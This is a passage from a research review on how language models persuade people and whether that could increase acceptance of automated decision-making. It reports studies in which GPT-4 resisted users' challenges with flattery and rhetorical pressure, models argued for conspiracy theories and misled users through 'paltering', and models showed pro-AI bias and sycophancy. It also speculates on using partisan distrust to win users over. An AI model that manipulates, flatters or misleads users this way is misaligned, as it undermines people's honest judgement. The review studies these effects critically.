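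People were more supportive of handing the decision to AI when they learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as the other party's choice raised this support by over 45%. The estimate applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of what they read, so the average effect across all readers was smaller.

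The information was only about Powell, so support for the machine rose because support for him fell. A model could use the same approach, especially if it knew the user's politics. But general complaints about human judgement may not be enough. Among Mechanical Turk workers who had read positive comments about AI, 26% said a comment about its accuracy had convinced them most. Only 7% and 6% picked the two about people being swayed by tiredness or mood, although people aren't always good judges of what convinced them. Naming an official whom the user already distrusts might persuade them more than such complaints.

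Acceptance gained this way may not last. A Democrat who wants an algorithm to set interest rates because a Republican appointed the chair has less reason to want it once a Democrat has appointed the next one. Such acceptance may also be limited to decisions that people see as partisan. It may not extend to pension advice, for example, because few savers know or care how their adviser votes.

### From a written text to a conversation

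If eight expert comments can make people more favourable to automated public decisions, a model that supplies similar information in conversation should be able to as well. Some evidence supports this inference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political issues, conversations changed opinions more than short texts did. In the experiment on AI and energy, text from a scientist had almost the same effect as text from a journalist, which suggests that the content mattered more than the source.

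Scientists and journalists are human and have no obvious stake in whether more decisions are automated. A chatbot that argues for more automated decisions is more like a salesman recommending his own product, so people might discount its arguments. Or they might take a good argument as a sign that the machine is competent enough to decide. No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same argument for automated decisions from a model and from a person, so it is unclear which reaction is more common.

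Unlike someone reading a list of comments, a chatbot user can also reply. Suppose a chatbot argues that software should decide benefit claims, and the user asks how she could appeal. An honest answer might mention the risk that made most of Wuttke and colleagues' participants want less AI. A model told to argue only one side might play down that risk, while a model without that instruction might raise it before she asks. The same facts could therefore affect her differently depending on what the model leaves out.

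People may also change their opinions without changing what they do. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, those from which people said they had learned more also tended to change opinions more (r = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match). Telling the models to use information increased their effect on opinions but not on actions. If the same is true of automated decisions, a model could use facts to convince the saver that software should choose funds for everyone without persuading her to hand over her own account.

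So it is reasonable to infer that language models can make people more accepting of automated decisions, particularly decisions such as where to send building inspectors, on which written information has already changed opinions. The inference is much weaker for parole decisions, where the same information had little effect, and weaker still for whether people will rely on automated systems or delegate decisions to them. The size of the effect is unknown in every case.

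Researchers could test without much difficulty whether a chatbot's arguments lead people to rely more on automated decisions. They could randomly assign people to hear a chatbot argue that software should decide benefit claims, to hear a person make the same case, or to chat with the same bot about travel. A week later, in an apparently unrelated survey, they could ask participants for their views on automated decisions and have them choose whether software or an official should decide a small payment of their own.

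## What makes a language model's arguments persuasive

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on how a model might persuade people to rely more on automated decisions comes from research on how models argue about politics. Several large studies have varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes a conversation persuasive. Almost all their results concern opinions, though one experiment also measured whether people gave away money.

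### Size, training, instructions and personal details

In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models arguing about 707 political issues. A short text written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with the model moved them about 3 points more. A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a small experiment can easily miss a 3-point advantage.

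The UK team also estimated how much other changes added to the persuasive effect of a conversation:

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising reply each turn (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply each turn (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
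| Giving the model details about the person | 0.4 |

The first row comes from open models. The researchers gave them all the same conversational training, so they could fairly study the effect of size. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them must come from changes OpenAI made in later training. That gap is bigger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

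The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect.

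Tailoring arguments to personal details mattered much less than many people had feared. Some models received a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received the person's age, education and politics. No method of using these details added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, models moved people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques from psychology, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

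### More claims, less accuracy

The instructions that produced more factual claims also tended to change more minds. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but this is very uncertain (the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99) because it is based on only eight sets of instructions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so a model told to use evidence may also have organised its arguments better, which could account for some of the extra persuasion.

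Newer models may make more claims even when given the same instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the persuasion instructions from the UK experiments on 60 of the UK statements, and their chatbot made about 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the UK experiments. They suspect the newer model is the reason, though they didn't compare models directly.

Another language model checked the UK claims against the web and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points on average, and 30%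 of the claims in them were inaccurate.

The false claims probably weren't what made these conversations persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the experiments, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and then turn to weaker material. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their better evidence is that, once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

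### Models against debaters and canvassers

Early models were roughly as persuasive as people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found no difference on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had much more skill and stronger incentives.

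In three of the four experiments, people rated one of ten UK policy statements, had a typed conversation with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The partner was either a person or a model arguing for the statement, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | Further points gained by AI |
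| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance.

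The AI lost its advantage when it was held to about the speed and message length of human debaters. Normally it sent about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. A version limited to about 55 words per message, sent after 92 seconds, did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits. People also thought the arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, and both ratings fell nearly twice as far as their enjoyment did. These results fit the idea that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. But the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Someone who gets 294 words at once may also have less chance to think of objections than someone who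 reads 54 words and waits.

The rules also made the task harder for the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send far more information than these debaters did. The experiments show that models beat experts who have to compose every message on the spot, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

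The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a single donation achieves, because similar information had worked in their petition experiments.

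These effects shrank greatly over time, as GPT-4o's had in the study of 707 issues. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had talked about the charity received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

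### Elections, with and without facts

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved people's preferences by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that shift remained a month later.

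The effect was over 10 points in a related experiment about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Voters had presumably heard much less about the proposal than about Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

Effects in Canada and Poland were larger than in the American presidential race. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after a conversation supporting him than after one supporting his main rival, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the equivalent figure for Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points. Each figure compares two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so it is larger than the effect of a single conversation.

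Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and this made them less persuasive. Conversations supporting Poilievre raised the share of Canadians planning to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when the chatbot could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it couldn't. The restriction didn't significantly reduce the effect on intentions to vote for Carney, or on voting intentions in Poland. People can warm to a candidate without changing their vote, so voting intention can miss some persuasion, but the result is still a reason not to treat facts as the only thing that persuades people.

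### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If evidence is so important, models should be able to persuade people of true claims more easily than false ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a secret plot behind President Kennedy's assassination. GPT-4o then argued for or against it, and people rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true.

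| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

These are changes from before to after, with no neutral conversation for comparison, but chance decided which side each person heard.

When the model wasn't instructed to be accurate, it was on average no more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. OpenAI's normal safeguards didn't help, because the standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the one without safeguards.

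Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half. In about 15% of these conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often starting out in support but moving away from it as it introduced accurate facts. Even when it kept arguing for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the accuracy instruction.

The model still raised belief somewhat, although its claims scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, a model can mention that officials destroyed some documents but leave out that they did so routinely.

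The change in belief was easy to reverse, at least in the short term. In the first two experiments, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them and talked to another AI that corrected the first one's false claims. They then believed the theory less than they had at the start.

### Is this a good way to change minds?

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the election experiments and the UK study good news because, if facts work better than psychological tricks, models persuade people much as a well-informed friend would. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation. On this view, it is reasonable to change your mind after hearing good evidence, whether or not a machine supplied it.

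Stafford also expects lies to be self-defeating in the long run, because people who discover that a model makes things up will stop believing it. Books can also be full of lies, but readers learn which ones to trust.

The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that it is encouraging to see evidence persuade people, but she worried that they are "swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". People have little reason to change their minds because of a claim they can't check, unless they have grounds to trust the speaker. In the debater experiments, the AI made 37 claims in a typical conversation of 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look them up while also reading and replying.

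Evidence from those experiments supports Roskies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some people may have taken the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong, although Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as that more claims give each person a better chance of hearing one that matters to them.

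Stafford is right that models have no secret technique and that much of their persuasiveness comes from facts. His prediction about lies is more doubtful, because people can only punish a model for lying if they find out, and in these conversations they mostly didn't. They might learn of a lie later from a friend or a newspaper, but paltering would be hard to catch even then, because each misleading statement would pass a fact-check.

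How benign this persuasion is depends largely on who controls the model and what they tell it to do. In the conspiracy experiment, an accuracy instruction only a few lines long gave the truth a clear advantage, but a company selling automated decisions might not include such an instruction.

### How much carries over to automated decisions

Checkable facts persuade best in these experiments, and a model arguing for automated decisions can produce dozens of them about error rates, waiting times and costs. To take an invented example, it might tell someone that officials get 8 benefit claims in 100 wrong and software only 5, and that the software takes two days instead of nine weeks. Both statements could be true even if the software's mistakes fall mostly on people with irregular incomes, who then wait months for an appeal. A model that left this out would be paltering, which means misleading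 someone with true statements.

Many people also have weak opinions on the subject, which should make them easier to persuade. Few have thought about whether software should decide benefit claims, so their opinions are probably more like those on the Massachusetts drug proposal than those on Harris and Trump. In the debater experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more). Opinions about some other automated decisions will be harder to change. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, written information hardly changed opinions about parole. Opinions on benefit claims that are weak enough to change in one conversation may also change back in a later one.

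The biggest difference from these experiments is that a chatbot used to promote automated decisions is itself an automated system. The model used to argue for Carney was promoting a human candidate, and in the debater experiments the researchers never told people whether they were talking to a machine. Neither result shows how people respond when they know that an argument for trusting machines was generated by one.

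Arguing well might make a language model more persuasive by increasing people's trust in it. In the first conspiracy experiment, agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for a theory, and by 0.37 when it argued against one. The experiment had no neutral chat for comparison, so some of this rise may come from simply using a chatbot. But accuracy doesn't explain why trust rose more when the model argued for conspiracy theories.

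A factual mistake could hurt a chatbot's case more when it argues for relying on software than when it argues about politics. A wrong immigration figure weakens its argument about immigration, but a user who notices that it got the software's error rate wrong has also just seen a machine make an error, which is what put Dietvorst's participants off using an algorithm. Since people in the debater experiments seldom noticed inaccurate claims, a single conversation seems more likely to raise trust than to lower it, but this is an untested guess.

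Getting someone to delegate a decision would take more than changing their opinion. The charity experiment suggests that a model should explain what the person's own action would achieve. For the woman with savings to invest, that would mean showing what she would gain by letting an app choose her funds, rather than arguing that software generally chooses well. But the result may not carry over to her case, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than handing over her savings.

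## Influence from models that were not told to persuade

*Pro-AI bias* is a model's tendency to rate AI options above comparable alternatives. If ordinary models show this bias in their advice, they could influence far more people than a deliberate campaign would. Most savers will ask an ordinary model what to do with their money, and few will ever use a chatbot instructed to argue for automated investing.

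### How highly models rate AI

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. They first asked each model to rank its top five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to pursue or what kind of start-up to found. They worded each of the 20 questions in five ways, and none mentioned AI.

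AI appeared in 75.2% of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so models usually put it first. Nearly every list about study and start-ups included it, compared with 61.5% of those about careers and 41.5% of those about investment.

Trabelsi and colleagues don't count this as bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. AI may be a good answer to "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" All the questions asked for the best or most promising current options, and the paper cites other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. A model might not mention AI to a saver who asked how to prepare for retirement.

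The other two experiments compared models' estimates with official records. For the salary experiment, the researchers took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from US government files and matched them by year, occupation, state, industry, pay level and whether they were full-time. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Across the 11 models, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

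Even closely matched jobs can differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a further test in which they changed only the title. For example, if a record for a "machine learning engineer" is matched with one for a "software engineer", the model estimates each job's salary under both titles. The occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions stay the same within each comparison, so any change in the estimate must come from the title.

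Across 495 such pairs, the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In the official records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. By this standard, the models overestimated the pay of AI jobs relative to their matches by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

This test isolates the effect of the title, but the titles may differ in other ways besides whether they refer to AI. For example, "machine learning engineer" might also sound more specialised than "software engineer". The researchers would have preferred to add or remove only the word "AI", but the files contained too few pairs of titles that differed only by that word.

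A bigger problem is that the official figures are "prevailing wages", the standard rate for a kind of job, which employers may exceed. If employers pay AI specialists further above the standard rate than they pay other people, the models' estimates could be closer to actual salaries than the comparison suggests. The title clearly changes the estimate, but it's less clear how much of the change is a mistake.

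In the last experiment, models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college programme had awarded in a given year. They saw the previous year's number and the college's type, size and region. Across 608 yearly records, half for AI programmes and half for other computing programmes, they overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28.5% more than the others, with a margin of error from 12.8% to 46.3%. A general enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain this, because both groups were computing programmes.

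That percentage makes the gap seem larger than it is, because many of the programmes were tiny. In 209 of the 608 records, the true number of awards was zero, so the researchers added one to every count before calculating ratios. If a model predicted three awards for an AI programme and two for its match, and neither made any, the ratio would be (3 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or 1.33. This would count as a 33% greater overestimate, although the predictions differ by only one award. Among the 462 records that had a figure for the previous year, the gap was smaller, at 14.6%, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

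All three experiments measure what models output, not what users then believe or do. Trabelsi and colleagues leave the effect on users' decisions to future work. Their results are also about AI as an industry and a field of study, not AI as a decision-maker. If the saver buys an AI fund because a chatbot ranked it first, she may be no more willing than before to let software choose her funds.

Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more relevant 2026 paper by Bo, Mok and Anderson on whether models prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. It found that models' biases towards algorithms and human experts were inconsistent. So even if ordinary models overrate AI jobs, they won't necessarily recommend automated decisions.

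### A model with no assigned position

A model's leaning matters more if it changes what users think. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 616 people in the UK, using a topic on which GPT-4o seemed likely to lean one way. Participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far), before and after a spoken conversation of about ten minutes. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of having the conversation.

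Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a version of the model with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, equivalent to 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other versions had instructions to hold a position if it was tenable, but not to persuade anyone. The one that held that same view moved people 0.96 points towards it, and the one that held the opposite view moved them 0.38 points the other way.

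The model's lean also seems to have affected how well it argued. It addressed the reasons given by 82.7% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 24.5% when it argued that feminism had gone too far, where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may just be fewer widely accepted arguments for the second position. But if models lean towards automated decisions, a user who asks for both sides could get a better case for automation than against it.

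Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the transcripts for *sycophancy*, meaning reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it, and found it in 98.2% of conversations with the version that had no position and in about 87% of the others. People in sycophantic conversations felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change detectably more than other people's.

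This null result is weak. Almost every conversation was sycophantic, so only about 40 of the 452 could serve as a comparison, and hardly any of those involved the version without a position. The estimated association with opinions was −0.05 points, but its margin of error runs from about −0.5 to 0.4, which includes an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift.

The direction of the shift is better evidence that flattery doesn't explain it. The average opinion moved one way, and people who had initially disagreed with the model's apparent lean moved more. Flattery alone should have strengthened each person's existing opinion and pushed the two sides apart.

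Other explanations remain. People who spent ten minutes talking about women's equality had thought about it for longer than people who recorded a short statement, and may also have felt more pressure to sound supportive. A control group that talked for ten minutes about arguments on both sides would have helped test these explanations. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

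An experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), which Frantzi's paper and another discussed below both cite, also supports the idea that a model's bias can influence its users. The models in it had a partisan bias but no instructions to persuade. They shifted participants' opinions and how participants divided a budget, even when the bias went against the participants' own party. Recognising the bias gave people little protection. But the researchers had built the bias in deliberately, so it may have been stronger than any bias in an ordinary model.

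### Was framing enough?

A model can also favour one side by choosing which values to emphasise. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such framing alone can change people's minds when all the facts are accurate. The analysis covered 336 Americans who discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots and rated, on an eight-point scale, how much they wanted to spend. One chatbot was neutral. The others used the language of thrift and economic stability to argue for lower or higher spending.

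| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
| --- | --- |
| For lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| For higher spending | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot that argued for higher spending differed significantly from the neutral one. More importantly, Wise and colleagues instructed both framed chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and the neutral chatbot to avoid persuasion, so they did not test framing alone. The result therefore belongs with those for models instructed to persuade. To isolate framing, all three chatbots would need the same instructions apart from the values they emphasised.

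Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from the chatbot's position. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored lower spending, 12 ended up wanting more, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Another 178 people started the study but dropped out or didn't complete the required six exchanges, and their absence could easily matter more than a difference of three people.

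### A friendly manner

The way a model converses may affect how people see machines, even when the model takes no side. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. This assumption is one reason someone might want a human to decide their benefit claim. If ordinary conversation with a chatbot weakens this assumption, the chatbot could make automated decisions seem more acceptable without mentioning them.

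The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational assistant more, which Liao and Sundar attribute to a weaker negative machine heuristic.

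This is the most direct evidence so far that a chatbot's style can make people less wary of machines. But participants judged one assistant after one question, and they weren't asked to let it decide anything. The researchers also varied the assistant's style, not the heuristic, so the style may also have increased trust in some other way, such as by making the answer seem better tailored to the question.

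The researchers randomly gave participants a small warning icon, a button they had to press to verify the answer, an optional verification button, or nothing. Nearly half of the people with the optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

People who choose to check an answer may already be more suspicious than those who don't, which makes the results for the optional button harder to interpret. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether people with a button would still have accepted correct answers.

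Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could also search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself. This suggests that optional checks will work poorly, because the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also the least likely to verify it. A warm style made people agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong, which indirectly increased their reliance. These findings concern reliance on particular answers, which is closer to reliance on decisions than the trust ratings in the health experiment are.

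### When users challenge an answer

When users check an answer by questioning the chatbot, it may defend what it has already said. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

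MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes three stages in how the model responded when consultants questioned its recommendation. It first sent more statistics and other supporting information, much of it unrequested. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

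The researchers sorted these tactics into the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's theory of rhetoric:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did |
| --- | --- |
| Credibility (*ethos*) | Apologised for errors but called them minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed missing data |
| Logic (*logos*) | Compared figures, gave precise-looking numbers, and reframed the analysis to support its conclusion |
| Emotion (*pathos*) | Echoed the consultant's words, agreed with their points, and wrote of what "we" should do |

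These categories are so broad that almost any reply would fit one of them. A good human adviser asked to justify a recommendation will also show her calculations and compare figures. The classification doesn't separate honest explanations from the replies that matter most, which are those that defended a wrong answer or played down a real error. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, doubts that the task even had a correct answer.

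The classification also doesn't show that the tactics worked. One of the researchers told Walsh that users may be persuaded or just worn down, but Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in. Accounts also differ on the number of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The accounts may differ because only 72 of those consultants challenged the model.

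It's also unclear how current models would behave. Downes points out that the GPT-4 in the study dates from 2023. The University of Arizona's *Study* of seven models found nearly the opposite problem, with generative AI giving in to misinformed pressure and argument. Both findings could be true, since a model might defend its answer against a vague "are you sure?" but give in to a user who confidently asserts something false. Either way, a user wouldn't learn much about whether the answer was right by arguing with the model, so the saver would do better to look up the fund's fees herself.

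### From a biased answer to greater reliance

Ordinary models could make people rely more on automated decisions only if their answers favoured such decisions. Trabelsi and colleagues have shown that models often recommend AI and, by the available benchmarks, overestimate AI salaries and degrees. It is an inference that models also favour automated decisions over human ones, and Bo, Mok and Anderson found inconsistent biases, which count against it.

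The model's pro-AI bias would then have to change what users think. The feminism experiment makes it likely that this can happen without any instruction to persuade, but no published experiment seems to have traced a change in users' opinions to such a bias. The 0.37-point shift is a poor guide to how large the change would be, because people have argued about feminism for much longer than about automated benefit decisions. Hewitt and colleagues' chats about how chatbots should behave changed opinions, but the changes tended to follow those in deliberative polls among people, so they look more like the result of thinking about the subject than of a bias in the models.

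Small effects might add up over months of use. Wise and colleagues cite an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which people who repeatedly interacted with a biased algorithm became more biased themselves, and often underestimated its influence. But in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that was trying to persuade people had very little effect after eight weeks of occasional arguments for basic income. A model that only ranks AI first in some of its lists would probably have less effect.

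The last step is from a changed opinion to a changed decision. Yazan's results link a warm style to reliance on wrong answers, and Fisher's biased models changed how people divided a budget, but neither study shows people handing over more decisions because a model overrated AI. Researchers could test this by giving savers advice from either an ordinary model or one adjusted to remove its pro-AI bias, then offering them all a choice between a human adviser and an automated one.

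## From a changed opinion to a followed recommendation or a delegated decision

Acceptance, reliance and delegation don't always occur together, so an experiment that records only opinions can't show whether persuasion changes behaviour. Experiments that record behaviour mostly study single recommendations, which are easy to test: a person makes a decision, a model argues about it, and the person decides again.

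### An assistant that argued against the experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had proposed for a flood barrier in an invented city. The experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

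Every participant received the same counterarguments, but from one of four versions of the assistant. The first answered plainly. The second explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and said it was doing so. The third added praise and emojis, and the fourth did everything the second and third did.

| Version | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
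| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Personal context | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Personal context and warm | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal context or warmth made it less persuasive, while the version with both didn't differ detectably from the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument, since they added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget. Emojis may also have made the assistant seem less competent. The researchers didn't test either explanation, but the result is consistent with the small benefit from personal details in the UK political experiments.

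None of this showed up in the decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of initial approvers switched, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But each version had only about 73 initial approvers, so the margin of error on the gap between any two versions is about 16 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of style.

The decisions changed much more than the ratings did. Across all four versions, confidence in the experts fell from 67 to 60 points, while approval of their budget fell from 71.5% to 33.4%. One reason may be that people were asked whether to approve the budget "as is", and someone can respect the experts but think their figure is a bit high.

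Another reason is that a yes-or-no decision changes only when a person's opinion crosses a threshold. Suppose ten people would each reject the budget if their confidence fell below 60. If they all start at 65, a 7-point fall changes all ten decisions, but if they all start at 90, it changes none. The same shift in opinion can therefore change many decisions or none, depending on how many people were already close to the threshold.

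Yazan and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The assistant always spoke last and could answer questions, while the experts never got to reply. A human critic with the same arguments might have changed just as many decisions. Each of the assistant's answers also ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget.

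The study also had no group without an assistant, so some of the 57% who switched overall might have done so just from thinking again. Rethinking can't be the whole explanation, because only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. But the decision was also easy to change, because the city was fictional and nobody lost anything by choosing badly.

The barrier in the story was automated, with sensors that predicted changes in the water level and adjusted the barrier. So the language model was arguing, in effect, that human experts worried too much about an automated system, which is close to the kind of persuasion that nobody has tested directly. But the questions were about the budget, the experts and the assistant, not about whether a machine should control the barrier.

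### Does a more persuasive explanation help?

A machine's recommendation often comes with an explanation, and a company could easily make that explanation more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more persuasive explanation would make people follow the recommendation more often. They recruited 320 people to judge 20 cases each. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. A school or a lender might want to automate these predictions.

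In each case, people saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only that. The others also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Everyone then chose an answer and learned whether it was right.

The researchers had registered in advance their predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often but answer less accurately. The results supported neither prediction.

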